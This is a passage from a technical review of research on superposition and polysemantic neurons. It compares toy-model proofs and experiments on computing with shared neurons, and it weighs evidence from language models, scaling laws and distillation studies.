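Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemanticity are consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry, but they measure neither in their experiments. Fracture and capacity pressure even predict opposite uses of neurons, because a fractured network builds the same shape twice, while a network short of neurons would avoid that duplication.

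Two members of the same team later tried to make a network's neurons more orderly by changing the loss. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. A network trained this way drew a nearly identical butterfly, and its neurons were visibly more regular.

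They also tested the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Such models often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Adding the penalty to ordinary weight decay cut the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12. That figure excludes the training of the second network, and the task is tiny. Still, in both cases activations became more regular with no apparent loss of accuracy.

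### Neurons that respond to a word

In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers decide that two inputs are unrelated. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both its financial and riverside senses looks polysemantic when inputs are compared by meaning, but it may just detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared word forms.

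They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distant meanings, and compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, where the target words were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. For each pair, they measured how similar the neuron activations were at the target words. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

In every model, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither, which gives a ratio of 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

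Much of this effect is present before the network does any processing. The ratio for GPT-2's raw token vectors is already 0.71. In BERT and ELECTRA, two models that process text in both directions, even the first layer has a lower ratio than the token vectors. This looks more like a network starting with the word and gradually computing its meaning than like compression.

Sparse autoencoders show the same pattern. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the learned features active for these words responded about equally to both meanings. Quadrupling the number of learned features in GPT-2's autoencoder hardly changed the proportion, so a shortage of features doesn't seem to be the cause.

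It is less clear how much this inflates counts of polysemantic neurons. Among inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form, but Ait Hou and Hwa note that this isn't an estimate for text in general. Their correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that were polysemantic by the standard score, though they consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the strongest word detectors.

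One of their examples also fits the explanation poorly. A learned feature in GPT-2 responded to both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Because it responds to so many unrelated words, it can hardly be a detector for one of them.

### Telling the causes apart

The right remedy depends on why a neuron is mixed. If useful features outnumber dimensions, separating them at the same width should raise the loss, and adding width should help. If the mixing is incidental, separating the features can leave the loss unchanged, but a wider layer trained in the same way will produce new mixed neurons. It is then more promising to change the starting weights or the penalty or, as Lecomte and colleagues suggest, to split a mixed neuron in two and train further. A neuron that only looks mixed because it detects a word has no mixing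 to remove.

Inspecting a polysemantic neuron does not show whether it is polysemantic because of superposition or by accident. Counting recoverable features per dimension, as Shi and colleagues do, can show that a layer is in superposition, but some of its polysemantic neurons could still be accidents. A low count doesn't rule out superposition, because researchers may not have found all the features.

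If features share a neuron by chance, retraining the network from new random weights should mix different features each time, so a mixture that recurs needs another explanation. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that polysemantic structure in language models recurs across architectures and training regimes, which counts against chance initialisation as the only cause. Mixtures that change between runs are harder to interpret, because a network short of dimensions may also pair equally suitable features at random.

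Varying the layer's width separates the two predictions more sharply. Sharing forced by a shortage of neurons should stop once the layer has as many neurons as features, while the collisions Lecomte and colleagues describe should continue well beyond that point and decrease only in inverse proportion to width. But this test requires training many copies of the network and knowing roughly how many features there are.

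The most direct test for a particular network is to separate its features while keeping the width and training data the same, then compare the loss on new data before and after, excluding any added penalty. If the loss is no higher with separated features, mixing them gave no benefit. A higher loss would suggest capacity pressure, but less conclusively, because training may have failed to find a better arrangement.

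## Computing with shared neurons

A capable model has to compute new features as well as store old ones. For example, a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan is roughly the AND of "the first name is Michael" and "the surname is Jordan". Computing an AND takes a nonlinear step, and a layer has only one per neuron. Step 4 of the argument therefore requires that each neuron can help compute several features, and that training produces this sharing.

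### Absolute values from too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its input features, which were zero on most inputs and otherwise lay between −1 and 1. One absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With six neurons for three features, training found this exact solution. They then gave a network 40 neurons for 100 features of declining importance. Without sharing neurons between features, 40 neurons can compute only 20 absolute values.

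When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each handled many of the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was heavily mixed. In between, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from one feature, so anyone who checks only those will think the neuron is more specialized than it is.

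The researchers traced how one of these networks kept errors down. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and its output weights are ½ for the first absolute value and 2 for the second. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is zero, the neuron's activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds ¼ to the first. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is zero, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. The uneven weights thus keep the error in the first output small but make the error in the second large. To correct the larger error, a second neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. This pushes that output below zero, and a ReLU then sets it to zero.

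So gradient descent can train neurons to share computation, at least in a small network whose outputs pass through a ReLU. The experiment doesn't show how many functions a layer of a given width could compute.

### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder task of computing the AND of every pair of n on/off features. A single neuron can compute the AND of one pair exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons.

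Their construction uses far fewer neurons when only a few features are active at once:

- Each neuron connects to each feature with a small probability p. Connections have weight 1.
- Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active.
- To read the AND of two features, a linear readout averages the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and p is 0.05. About p² × 10,000 = 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair. If both features are active, all 25 neurons have an activation of at least 1, so their average is 1 or slightly more. If only one is active, along with two features outside the pair, a neuron is active only if it also connects to one of those two. About a tenth of the 25 do, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. Each neuron contributes to the averages for more than a thousand different ANDs, and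 averaging keeps the errors small.

These figures are averages, and some pairs are unlucky. By chance, a few of the 499,500 pairs will share only a handful of neurons, or share neurons that other features often activate. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer can keep the error of every AND below ε, on every input with at most a fixed number of active features, with a width of order

log⁸n / ε²

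For very large n this is far fewer than n²/2 neurons, but the logarithmic factor is large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸n is about 25 billion if the logarithm is base 2. With natural logarithms it is about 1.3 billion. An error of 0.1 multiplies either figure by 100, which gives between 130 billion and 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures don't estimate what a network needs, but they show that the theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller layer at this size. Smaller layers may well work on typical inputs, as the example with 10,000 neurons suggests.

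The construction also assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer can only read them with noise, and the required width rises to about √n/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers between computations to reduce them. For a deep circuit with n features at each stage, they sketch a proof that a width of about n^(2/3) is enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of active features.

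They also prove that the AND of any two features can be read linearly from a wide enough layer with random weights. The readout adds the activations of the neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, which raises the average activation after the ReLU. Finding that an AND can be read from a trained layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

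### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

If a fixed number of features are active at once, the width needed to store N features grows in proportion to log N. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing N features takes far more width, of order √(N log N), when the same architecture must be able to perform any task in a large family.

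Their proof counts the possible tasks. Suppose a network receives N features and outputs them in an order set by its weights. Each of the N! possible orders needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂N. For a million features, log₂(N!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, and a square layer with that many weights is about 1,500 neurons wide. The network does no logic, so it needs all of these weights just to specify which input goes to which output.

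The same count applies to a list of N chosen ANDs. It also holds if the network is allowed to fail on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs. In that case, Adler and Shavit select tasks that differ on many inputs, so that a network that makes some errors on one task still can't qualify as performing another.

They also construct networks that nearly reach this limit, with a width of order √N log N. Each AND is assigned a random set of neurons, and the network routes both of the AND's inputs to that set. The sets overlap, but extra steps remove all the resulting noise, so these networks can be chained without errors building up. The main construction allows only two active inputs. For v active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log n, where n is the number of input features, and v2ᵛ alone is more than 10,000 when v is ten.

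The lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. More importantly, Shi and colleagues point out that it applies to a whole family of tasks and doesn't constrain any one function. The network of Hänni and colleagues computes about n²/2 ANDs with far fewer neurons than the bound would suggest, because "all pairs" is a single task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

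Which case is closer to a language model probably depends on what the model is computing. Nothing about the names "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so the weights have to record that association separately, as they would each AND in an arbitrary list. A regular grammar rule can cover many examples with little information. The bound is therefore a better guide to memorised facts than to rules.

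Even where the bound applies, a layer of m neurons could compute up to about m²/log m features, many more than m, so there is still plenty of room for sharing neurons. The separation between storing and computing also suggests that a network runs out of neurons before it runs out of dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* gives formulas for the width needed to store features so that every pairwise AND can be read off, when each AND has its own threshold unit. For 50 active features out of a million, the formulas give roughly 9,000 to 14,000 dimensions, depending on how the thresholds are set and how strictly errors are counted. That width is enough for all 500 billion ANDs, but computing them this way would take 500 billion threshold units. If a network needs many new features, the incentive to share neurons could be stronger than the incentive to share dimensions.

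### What training finds for pairwise ANDs

None of these proofs shows that gradient descent would find the constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer on the all-pairs task, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs. The network solved the task by sharing neurons, but every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, rather than the few connections per neuron used by Hänni and colleagues. The weights took roughly two values, for example 0.1 on about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 on the rest, in no apparent pattern.

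For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to which of the two weights they have on each input. If we ignore the other inputs and use a bias of 0.05, the average activations are:

| Weights on the two inputs | Neither active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
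| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout averages away over many neurons. Newgas estimates that when few inputs are active, this dense arrangement has less noise than the sparse one, because each AND can use every neuron in the layer.

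It is less clear that a shortage of neurons caused the sharing, because the network used the same arrangement even when it had one neuron for every pair and could have computed each AND exactly. Weight decay is a likely reason, since it favours many small weights over a few large ones. Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and found a similar pattern in the trained readout, so the binary weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The training loss also gave extra weight to the rare inputs on which one or both features in a pair were active, so that the far more common zeros would not dominate training.

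With ten or more active inputs, training began to find poorer solutions, especially when the network had no more neurons than inputs. In one of these solutions, the network output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing ANDs.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

A series of papers on a simpler task shows how hard it is to tell whether a trained network is computing with shared neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the correct output was x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried the input directly to the output, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features.

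The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50, with an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features about equally, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and they named it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

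Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the way the network represented its inputs. Braun and colleagues had assigned each feature a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions in such a space overlap by about 0.03 on average, so the residual connection leaked a little of every feature into every output. The correct answers contained no such leaks, and the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling them. In effect, the neurons were learning

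ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is the list of features and M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes them.

When Bhagat and colleagues varied the mixing, they found that for small M the advantage over the obvious solution grew almost in proportion to the size of M, and that without M there was no advantage. To test whether mixing merely helped gradient descent find a good solution, they took a network trained with mixing and kept training it without mixing. The error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or above. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. The neurons therefore seem to have lowered the loss largely by fitting the mixing term rather than by computing 100 ReLUs. The researchers didn't fully reverse-engineer the network, and a solution they built by hand from M reproduced its general behaviour but not its low loss.

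Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the correct output was ReLU(x). They made each feature active on 2% of inputs and varied the exponent in the loss. With squared error, the network computed half the features almost perfectly and did not compute the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect. They measured unevenness across features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by the average error. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents.

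The network trained on fourth powers had learned a code in which each feature activated five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron responded to ten to twelve features. The readout approximately inverted this code. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length, the strongest output always switched to the second feature. Ignoring half the features would have given a fourth-power loss about 28 times as high.

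They also replaced the trained weights with three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's code, another for all other neurons, and the scale of the readout. With the same code, this simpler network had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. A code they designed did about as well. This is strong evidence that the network computes with shared neurons. The code resembles the random connections of Hänni and colleagues, although the task has graded values instead of on/off features.

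### Why the exponent matters

We can calculate why squared error didn't produce sharing. Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1. The correct outputs for the 100 possible inputs form a 100 × 100 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network's outputs are weighted sums of only 50 activations, so its table has a rank of at most 50, which means its total squared error is at least 50, or 0.5 per input. Ignoring half the features achieves this minimum, so sharing can at best match it, as in storage with a linear readout.

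The fourth power penalises one large error much more than many small ones. An idealised code could spread its errors evenly, with leaks of equal size into all the inactive outputs:

| Solution | Squared error per input | Fourth-power error per input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features exact, 50 ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even code, active output at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Even code, active output at 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

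The last row uses the scale that minimises the fourth-power error. This scale reduces that error by a factor of almost 90 but raises the squared error by about 40%. The trained network's outputs are also too small. Shi and colleagues report that they average about 0.81 of the correct value, close to the 0.82 in the idealised code.

As with storage, the limit doesn't hold if the outputs pass through a ReLU. This probably explains why the absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error while the 50-neuron network did not, although the two networks also differ in how important their features are. One could test this by adding an output ReLU and a bias to the 50-neuron network and retraining it on squared error.

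### How far the pressure carries over

In both storage and computation, sharing lowers the error only if something limits the harm from interference, such as a nonlinear readout or a loss that tolerates many small errors. Otherwise, a network with too few neurons can leave out some functions instead of sharing neurons between them. The 50-neuron network did this under squared error, and each neuron then served one feature. A shortage of neurons for computation can therefore make a layer less capable without making it harder to interpret.

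Language models seem more likely to meet this condition than the 50-neuron network, but the toy experiments don't show whether they do. A transformer layer adds a weighted sum of its neurons' activations to the residual stream, as in the 50-neuron network. Later layers apply nonlinear functions that can filter out small leaks, as the output ReLU does in the absolute-value network. Language models also train on cross-entropy loss, which none of the trained networks described here used.

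The constructions also need very few features to be active at once. For storage, the number of active features can grow almost in proportion to the width, but most of the proofs for computation fix that number at a small value. Training on pairwise ANDs began to fail at around ten active inputs out of 100, and a language model may well have more features than that active on each token. It could still share neurons if most of those features didn't interact, but the toy tasks don't test this because they make every pair matter or every feature count equally.

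## Signs of superposition in trained language models

Researchers know every feature in the toy models because they created the data, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. Anyone who claims that a layer of a language model has more useful features than dimensions (step 1), or that training makes it compute with shared neurons (step 4), must therefore first guess what the features are.

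### What would count as proof

To fully demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to identify more features than a layer has dimensions, recover all their values from the activations with one readout, and then alter those values and check that the model's output changes accordingly. Shi and colleagues distinguish between recovering a feature and showing that the model uses it, because neither implies the other. Later layers may not use information that a readout recovers, or may use a feature that no readout recovers to the chosen accuracy. To show that pressure for capability caused the superposition, researchers would also have to vary that pressure while holding everything else fixed.

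The result also depends on the list of features. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each represents one feature. A nonlinear readout can recover those ten features and the AND of every pair, which makes 55 properties in ten dimensions, although no two of the original features share a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a realistic version. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three separate neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A classifier would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, but the same pattern would appear if the model stored the whole combination as one feature in superposition.

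### Compound words and French text

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect over 100 features using at most k neurons, and varied k to see how many neurons each feature needed.

Compound words are a likely place for superposition. "Social security" means something different from its two words, but the model receives it as two tokens, so an early layer has to detect the pair. Far more pairs exist than neurons, but only one pair can end at any given token, so the model never has to detect two at once. For 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that responded to the compound but not to either of its words in other pairs. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. A single neuron was therefore ambiguous, but the sum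 of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens, because each of the three had a different set of other triggers.

This is the clearest example of shared neurons inside a language model's hidden layers. The word-form effect that Ait Hou and Hwa measured probably doesn't explain it, because the phrases that activate one of these neurons share no words. But the result shows only that the sum carries the information, not that later layers compute it.

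As in the absolute-value network, someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations can miss its other triggers. When Gurnee and colleagues measured one of these neurons on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have a single meaning, such as "this text is in French". In the 70-million-parameter model, fixing the activation of such a French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same change raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

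The effect may be smaller in the larger model simply because more of its neurons carry information about French, which would not require more superposition. The effect shrank by roughly the same factor as the number of neurons grew, from about 12,000 to about 524,000. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because any search could miss a rare second meaning.

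The contrast between the two kinds of feature fits the toy models, in which important features get their own dimensions and rare features that are seldom active together share them. The weights give some further support. Neurons that filter out interference would be expected to have large input weights and negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. If this combination reliably indicates superposition, the amount varies a great deal within one model.

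### Millions of dictionary entries

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a direct count of features. Each direction they learn is called a latent, and the full set is a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

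| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but language models typically have thousands of dimensions, so nearly 12 million live directions must overlap. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. For 300 active latents out of 11.7 million, the toy-model formula E log(n/E) gives a critical width of about 3,200, up to a constant factor, so a layer of ordinary size could plausibly hold that many sparse features.

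However, the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and the number of live latents kept rising as they made it larger. The three results show no sign of a natural limit to this number. A larger dictionary may find features a smaller one missed, or it may split one feature among several latents.

Being able to recover the latents is also weak evidence, because the autoencoder computes every latent from the layer's activations. One could pick a million random directions in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, measure how far the activations extend along each, and set small values to zero. This would produce a million overlapping "features" that can be recovered perfectly, though the model might use none of them. Templeton and colleagues assume the superposition hypothesis as their reason for building the dictionary, so its size can't confirm the hypothesis.

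Individual latents provide better evidence. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing latents like it alters the model's output in ways that match their apparent meaning. To establish superposition this way, researchers would need to find more such features than the layer has dimensions and show that they are distinct.

### Why loss might fall in inverse proportion to width

Liu and colleagues instead asked how superposition would affect a model's loss. If two arrows of length one point in random directions in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is 1/m. This is because we can choose the axes so that the first arrow lies along one of them. The overlap is then one of the second arrow's m coordinates, and the squares of those coordinates add up to 1. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, a careful arrangement can hardly improve on this, because the Welch bound is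 also close to 1/m.

Interference is proportional to overlap, so the squared error it causes is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. If this interference dominates the loss, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that depends on width.

If a model of width m instead stored only the m most common features perfectly and dropped the rest, its loss would be proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. For 50,000 features whose frequencies are proportional to one over rank, as word frequencies roughly are, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce this loss by only about 18%, which is clearly different from what superposition predicts for language.

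In toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition and tried three patterns of feature frequency. They fitted the loss to a power law, 1/mᵃ, where m is the width. With strong superposition, the exponent a was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for the three patterns. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Strong superposition doesn't guarantee an exponent of 1, because the exponent rises if frequency falls faster than 1/rank^1.5. The rare features then overlap heavily and dominate the loss.

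### The fit to four model families

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the output head, the final matrix that turns a model's last activations into a score for every possible next token. Each token has its own row in this matrix, and they took that row as the feature's direction. They studied four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

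Every token had a row of clearly nonzero length, and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. They also showed that the argument carries over from squared error to cross-entropy, because when overlaps are small, the leading width-dependent part of the loss is again proportional to the squared overlaps.

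They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + a constant for each pair of model family and text collection

The constants cover everything unrelated to width, including the uncertainty of language itself. With 16 constants, one shared C and one shared exponent, the fit has 18 adjustable numbers. The fitted exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate check uses published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Their loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and that number grows as width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two powers gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

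Both exponents are close to 1 and far from what dropped tokens would produce. But the evidence about overlap is weaker than the evidence about loss. An output head with random, untrained rows would also have no zero rows and an average squared overlap of 1/m. The head must also score every token by design, so a vocabulary larger than the width forces its rows to overlap, whatever happens in the hidden layers. The study didn't examine the hidden layers, which contain the features that matter for the argument, such as facts and topics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match in exponents doesn't identify the mechanism behind the loss.

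Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors, so averaging reduces the loss in inverse proportion to width. They argue that this mechanism applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

### Separating width from depth

Model families usually get deeper as they get wider, and depth also affects loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, apparently because most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. If depth and width grow in proportion, a 1/depth term is indistinguishable from a 1/width term, so we can't tell from a family's losses how much each contributes.

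Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate them by fitting both terms at once, along with one for training time:

L = A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures the amount of training, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The paper estimates B, C and L₀ for Pythia from only six models, and acknowledges that this evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. The Chinchilla models cover more combinations of width and depth, and the formula fits them well. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its data cannot separate their effects.

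If the formula holds, it also limits how much loss overlap could cause. For a model with the best shape and the best split of computation between size and data, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1, so interference would account for about a third of the avoidable loss.

Liu and Gore also describe a more widely held rival view, that loss follows power laws because the data do. On that view, models learn common skills first, and the exponent depends on how quickly skills become rarer. If interference causes the power law in loss, moderate changes in feature frequency should change B but leave the exponent near 1. If the data cause it, the exponent should change too. Training families of models on deliberately altered text could therefore test the two views against each other.

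### An account based on gradients

The output head covers only one layer. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, measured a whole model's response to its input instead. For each input, they took the matrix J of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. They averaged JᵀJ over many inputs to get a matrix G, and combined its entries into one number:

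F = the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G

F is large if small changes in the input produce large changes in the output, especially if many of those changes have similar effects. In the toy autoencoder, J comes directly from the overlaps in WᵀW, which is why Sun and colleagues call their approach "gradient superposition".

One study trained small transformers in 152 shapes, at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters, varying depth against width at each size. Among the best shapes at each size, loss and F had a correlation of 0.97. Among models of the same size, the correlation was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upward, but −0.19 at 1 million and −0.06 at 1.6 million.

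Better models thus had a smaller F, at least above the smallest sizes. This doesn't establish that they have less superposition, because F mixes the strength of a model's responses with their overlap and, as Sun and colleagues state, doesn't count features. They also explain the correlation with an ordinary linear regression, where fitting noise enlarges the coefficients and so raises both F and the error. This can happen without more features than dimensions. In their toy autoencoder with the most data, the trained network had slightly higher loss than always guessing the average, which has an F of zero and represents nothing.

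The two accounts also differ on the best shape for a model. Liu and Gore's formula implies that the best width and depth both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun and colleagues found that the best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, which implies a power of only about 0.27 for width. Their models were tiny and all trained with a single recipe, so the difference may not persist in larger ones.

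### Squeezing a model into fewer dimensions

A more direct test of capacity pressure is to reduce the width and see what is lost. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose that a student needs a minimum width to hold all the teacher's features. If there are n features and each is active with probability p, this width is

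n × p × ln(1/p)

Since np is the average number of active features, this expression is the same as Guo and colleagues' critical width. In their theorem, Sarkar and Deka assume that a narrower student keeps the most important features and drops the rest, so its loss can't fall below the total importance of the dropped features.

They used a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and a width of 1,024 as the teacher. In its twelfth layer, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents had 28,665 live ones, of which about 218 were active per token. The formula then gives a minimum width of 1,065. They trained five students with the teacher's 24 layers but different widths:

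| Student width | Parameters | Latents it should drop, by the formula | Loss relative to the teacher (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Narrower students did worse, as the theorem predicts. Sarkar and Deka treat the widest student's loss as a baseline independent of width. With a baseline and a scale factor, their predictions fit the five losses closely (R² = 0.993).

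The fit is less impressive than it looks, because a plain power law in width, with no reference to features, gives an R² of 0.998. This power law levels off at 0.13 instead of near 0.586, so the five points don't determine the baseline. Narrowing the models also cut the parameters from 405 million to 18 million, and almost any theory predicts that a model with so many fewer parameters would do worse.

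Sarkar and Deka connect the widest student's remaining loss to the fact that 1,065 is slightly more than 1,024. But the teacher itself has a width of 1,024, so a student of the same design could in principle copy it exactly. Short training is a likelier cause, because the students were trained on about half a billion tokens and the teacher on nearly 300 billion. Training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by only 2.8%, but that doesn't show whether the widest one had finished learning.

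The minimum width also depends on the autoencoder. Doubling the number of live latents would raise it by only about 14% if the number active per token stayed at 218. But the minimum width is nearly proportional to the number active per token, which the researchers influence through the sparsity penalty.

Sarkar and Deka also checked whether six broad properties, including French, legal text and computer code, survived in the students. A simple linear classifier detected all six nearly as well in the student of width 128 as in the teacher. For French, its accuracy was 98.9% in the student and 99.4% in the teacher. By the formula, this student had lost 88% of the teacher's latents, so the missing ones would have to represent fine distinctions. Sarkar and Deka didn't test whether the latents predicted to disappear did so.

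These results also seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. Sarkar and Deka attribute the extra loss of a narrow model to features it leaves out, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to interference among features it keeps. Both studies include small Pythia models. The accounts could be compatible if a model keeps every token and drops finer features, but then the 1/width law for tokens is little help in estimating how many other features fit.

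### Whether larger models are more superposed

Whether larger models are more superposed depends on the measure. By two measures, they are less superposed. The average overlap between two directions falls as a model widens, and so does the number of tokens per dimension in the output head, unless the vocabulary grows. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50 tokens per dimension at a width of 1,000 and about six at a width of 8,000.

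Widening a model could raise or lower the number of hidden features per dimension, because a wider model may also represent features that a narrower one dropped. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, features per dimension peaked near the critical width and then declined. Nobody knows the critical width of a large language model. If such a model's loss falls as 1/width because of interference, then, going by the toy model, it is above that width, and widening it further would make its representation cleaner.

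Of the studies here, only Gurnee and colleagues' compares individual neurons across model sizes. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, and some facts and contexts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. But parts of speech and compound words needed about as many neurons at every size, and the smallest models used the fewest neurons for some simple properties of text. A larger model can also have several specific neurons in place of a general one. For example, a small model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A classifier for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more specific. None of these studies compares the number of recoverable features per hidden-layer dimension across model sizes.

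### How directly the evidence bears on the cause

The compound words are the best evidence that language models share neurons among features. The evidence ranks differently on whether capability pressure causes this sharing, because whether the researchers changed that pressure matters most.

| Evidence, most direct first | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
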